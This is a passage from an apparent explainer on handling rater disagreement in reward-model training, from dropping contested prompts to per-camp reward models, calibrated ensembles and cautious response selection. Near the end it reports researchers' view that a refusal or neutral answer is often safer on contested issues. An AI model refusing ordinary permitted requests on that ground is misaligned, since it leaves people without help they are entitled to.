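| Choose responses cautiously | Several scores per response | No | Evidence that low scores come from one group |

Training a separate reward model for each camp is the only option that requires knowing the camps, but a developer could use groups that raters say they belong to instead of inferring camps from a graph. For the other options, a graph is worth building only if it changes which one the developer chooses.

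### Should the developer drop the prompt?

Developers often discard samples that raters disagree on. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, removed 15% of its samples because raters reached no consensus. Its raters had an explicit criterion for each comparison, so their disagreements are more likely to be mistakes than those in ordinary preference data.

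The best reason to drop data is that the votes don't reflect a stable preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called one response much better chose it again three days later in 34 of 46 cases (74%). For slight preferences, the figure was 17 of 29 (59%), not far above chance. The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, it supports dropping weak preferences, as the researchers did, but not dropping prompts on which raters strongly disagree.

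Selective training can also improve the usual measures of performance. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labelled the comparisons used to train a larger one. Training on the 30% it labelled most confidently gave an average accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 66.7% for all of its labels and 65.7% for human labels. However, this accuracy is measured against a reference reward model that applies a single standard of quality, so it can't show whether the filter removed a minority's views.

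Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp and 20% to another, and the developer drops every prompt with less than 90% agreement. Given enough votes, this removes the prompts on which the minority firmly disagrees and leaves those on which the camps agree. The trained model will still answer questions about the missing topics, using its earlier training and what it learned from other prompts, so its answers won't necessarily be neutral.

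Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested ways of handling disagreement directly. People in the United States and Germany rated 1,761 responses to gender-related prompts, with about three raters per response. The researchers then trained seven language models to be less toxic, using a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. Only the treatment of disagreement varied:

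| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Raters fully agreed on only about 15% of the responses, so the last method had far less data, which probably explains part of its poor result. Averaging and majority voting are a fairer comparison because both give at most one label per response, and averaging did much better. Some of its advantage may come from cases where three raters gave three different scores, leaving no majority. The experiment also measured the outcome with a single toxicity score from another language model, so it shows that disagreement contains useful information, but not that minority views survived training.

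Verhoeven and colleagues' results weaken one practical argument for dropping contested prompts, that they waste the reward model's capacity. The researchers trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of the data, then compared its predictions for each pair of responses when the pair was in the training data and when it wasn't. Training on a pair changed the prediction most when the rater strongly preferred one response. In PRISM, pairs with opinionated answers on political topics tended to get middling predictions whether or not the model had trained on them. The model therefore seems to memorize little about such pairs, so dropping them would free little capacity, but keeping them unchanged may not teach it much either. PRISM has one rater per comparison, so the study had to infer conflict from the topics. It found no clear pattern of this kind in Community Alignment.

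Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake, even if it doesn't improve performance. They compare this to a court, which issues one binding decision by majority vote but records the dissenting opinions. They acknowledge that it is difficult in practice to distinguish such disagreement from error.

One alternative is to remove careless raters rather than divided prompts. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), strict filtering worked better when many users were careless, but removing a small percentage was enough when most were attentive. Removing raters instead of prompts keeps contested prompts in the data, provided that the measure of attentiveness doesn't classify people with unusual preferences as careless.

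Some developers change votes instead of dropping them. The filter in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps a label if two reward models agree with it and reverses it if they don't. People who checked the labels agreed with 86% of those kept and 92% of the reversals, so most reversals were probably corrections. But where 80% of people share a view, people checking the labels would usually approve of reversing the other 20%'s votes. Developers who use this kind of filter should exempt contested prompts.

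### More ratings, or a different question

More ratings can show that a 2-2 vote came from an unlucky sample of raters, but they won't settle a real disagreement. They are also most needed where people disagree. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *DARC* that the average score of a controversial response is harder to estimate. If the standard deviation of its ratings is twice as large, it needs about four times as many ratings for the same precision.

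Asking raters which responses are acceptable, instead of which they prefer, may reveal an answer that both camps can accept. Suppose there are three responses to the question about assisted dying. A argues for it, B argues against it, and C explains both positions. Half of the raters rank them A, C, B, and the other half rank them B, C, A. Every pairwise vote is then 50-50, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same reward. But if each rater accepts their first two choices, C gets 100% approval and the others get 50%.

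Chua and colleagues used this kind of question in their Malaysian study. Participants accepted more than one of the three responses 70% of the time, which a forced choice would have hidden. The study also found a "hidden consensus" on 79% of prompts, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two responses with majority support. The 79% figure therefore shows that participants were easy to satisfy, not that they agreed about which responses were good.

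A stricter test gives slightly better evidence of agreement. On 21.5% of prompts, all three participants accepted at least two of the same responses, compared with about 18% expected by chance. A developer who wants to find a response like C would need more than three raters per prompt.

Finer rating scales may also help. Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity by 0.242 with a five-point scale and 0.198 with a two-point scale, although the two-point version had less data because it left out neutral ratings. If the prompt itself is ambiguous, the developer can add the missing context and collect new votes. For example, if a user asks for the best way to get to Georgia, the developer could add that the user lives in Florida.

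### A reward model for each camp

If the camps are known, the developer can train one reward model on each camp's votes. A prompt that splits the whole pool 50-50 may split one camp 90-10 and the other 10-90, so each model has a clear preference to learn. However, each model trains on less data. If a minority camp contains 20% of the raters and everyone votes equally often, its model has only a fifth of the votes.

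Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from different demographic groups. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The differences were consistent across the seven models, but the gender effect was only about a seventh as large as the overall reduction in toxicity. Agreement within the groups was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44, so the groups were not camps with shared views. A rater graph might find groups that agree more, but each participant rated only five responses, far too few to build one.

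*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a filter that does almost the opposite of the one in Skywork-Reward-V2. To train a reward model for a cultural minority, it keeps only the comparisons on which the minority's label disagrees with a general reward model. This focuses training on the group's distinctive preferences, but it also raises the share of labeling errors. Suppose the general model matches the majority's view, and a minority genuinely disagrees with it on 10 of 100 comparisons and misclicks on 5 of the others. The filter keeps those 15, so a third of the training data is wrong. Asking the same raters again would help remove the misclicks.

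Raters may not divide into such camps. In PRISM and Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that giving each rater a personal set of preferences didn't improve predictions, so camp-specific models would probably add little on those datasets. Even where camps exist, the developer can't determine which model to give a user from the raters' camps alone, so users would have to choose a model or reveal enough about themselves for the system to choose one.

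### A set of reward models that matches the vote split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid having to identify camps. They train several reward models and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For a comparison between A and B,

predicted share for A = total weight of the reward models that score A higher

calibration error = average of (predicted share − actual share)² over all comparisons

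If 70% of raters prefer A, a single reward model that favours A predicts that all of them do, which gives a squared error of 0.09. Combining two models that favour opposite responses, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, reduces the error to 0.

Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of models needed for a given error doesn't grow with the number of raters. To see why, imagine drawing k raters at random and giving each one's preferences equal weight. The expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the actual share, so it can't exceed 1/(4k). Twenty-five reward functions are therefore enough for an error of 0.01. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers use an approximate method:

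1. Train the first reward model on the vote shares instead of the majority's choice.
2. Calculate how far the current set's predictions are from the actual shares.
3. Train another model to predict these errors, add it to the set and recalculate all the weights.
4. Repeat until another model no longer helps.

On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four reward models were enough to beat the lowest error that any single model could achieve. This result depends on counting only which response a model scores higher, because a single Bradley-Terry model can also represent a 70-30 vote, with a reward gap of 0.85. A set is useful when the developer trains a separate language model on each reward model, since together the language models can keep producing both kinds of response. A language model trained on a single reward model can end up almost always producing the kind that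 70% of voters preferred.

The method is designed to build reward models that disagree wherever raters split, even if the raters chose between A and B by tossing coins. The individual models can't be read as groups of raters, because many different populations could produce the same vote shares. Halpern and colleagues accept this because they doubt that people's preferences are stable enough across contexts to justify fixed groups. They also say that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views. A developer could therefore use the method for disputes about taste and handle contested political prompts separately.

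### Choosing responses cautiously

A developer can also leave the reward model and language model unchanged and be more careful about which response to show. Zou and colleagues' method generates several candidate responses and scores each one by

V = −(1/β) log(average of exp(−β × rating))

When β is close to 0, V is almost the average rating. A larger β gives more weight to low ratings. Suppose half the raters give one response a 9 and half give it a 3, while everyone gives another response 5.5. The first has the higher average, 6. At β = 0.1 it also has the higher V, 5.56, but at β = 1 its V is 3.69, below the second response's 5.5. A two-stage version finds the candidates whose V is close to the best and picks the one with the least spread.

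Few responses have enough human ratings for this calculation, so Zou and colleagues reword each response slightly and measure how much a reward model's score changes. This substitute worked fairly well. Of the 100 prompts where the score changed most, 64 were also among the 100 on which people disagreed most, compared with 20 expected by chance.

People then rated the chosen responses. On the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, the two-stage version's choices received an average rating of 8.34, compared with 7.62 for the responses that the reward model scored highest. The standard deviation of the ratings was also lower, at 0.65 compared with 1.00. On the 20% with the least disagreement, the two methods tied on 80 of 100 prompts.

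Some of the fall in spread is expected, because the researchers selected prompts on which the usual choice had an unusually high spread. These prompts also weren't very divisive, since two equal camps that rated a response 9 and 3 would produce a standard deviation of 3, not 1. The higher average suggests that the method often avoided responses that the reward model had overrated, which is useful but doesn't show that it can handle a real conflict of values.

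Strong caution can also give a small group close to a veto. If 95% of raters give a response a 9 and 5% give it a 3, its average is 8.7, but at β = 1 its V is 5.95, so a response that everyone rates 6 would beat it. A developer might want this if the 5% are a minority whom the response would seriously offend. If they are careless raters, the rule just gives everyone a worse answer. A developer can't distinguish these cases using the ratings of one response, but might be able to with a graph if the same people side with each other on other prompts.
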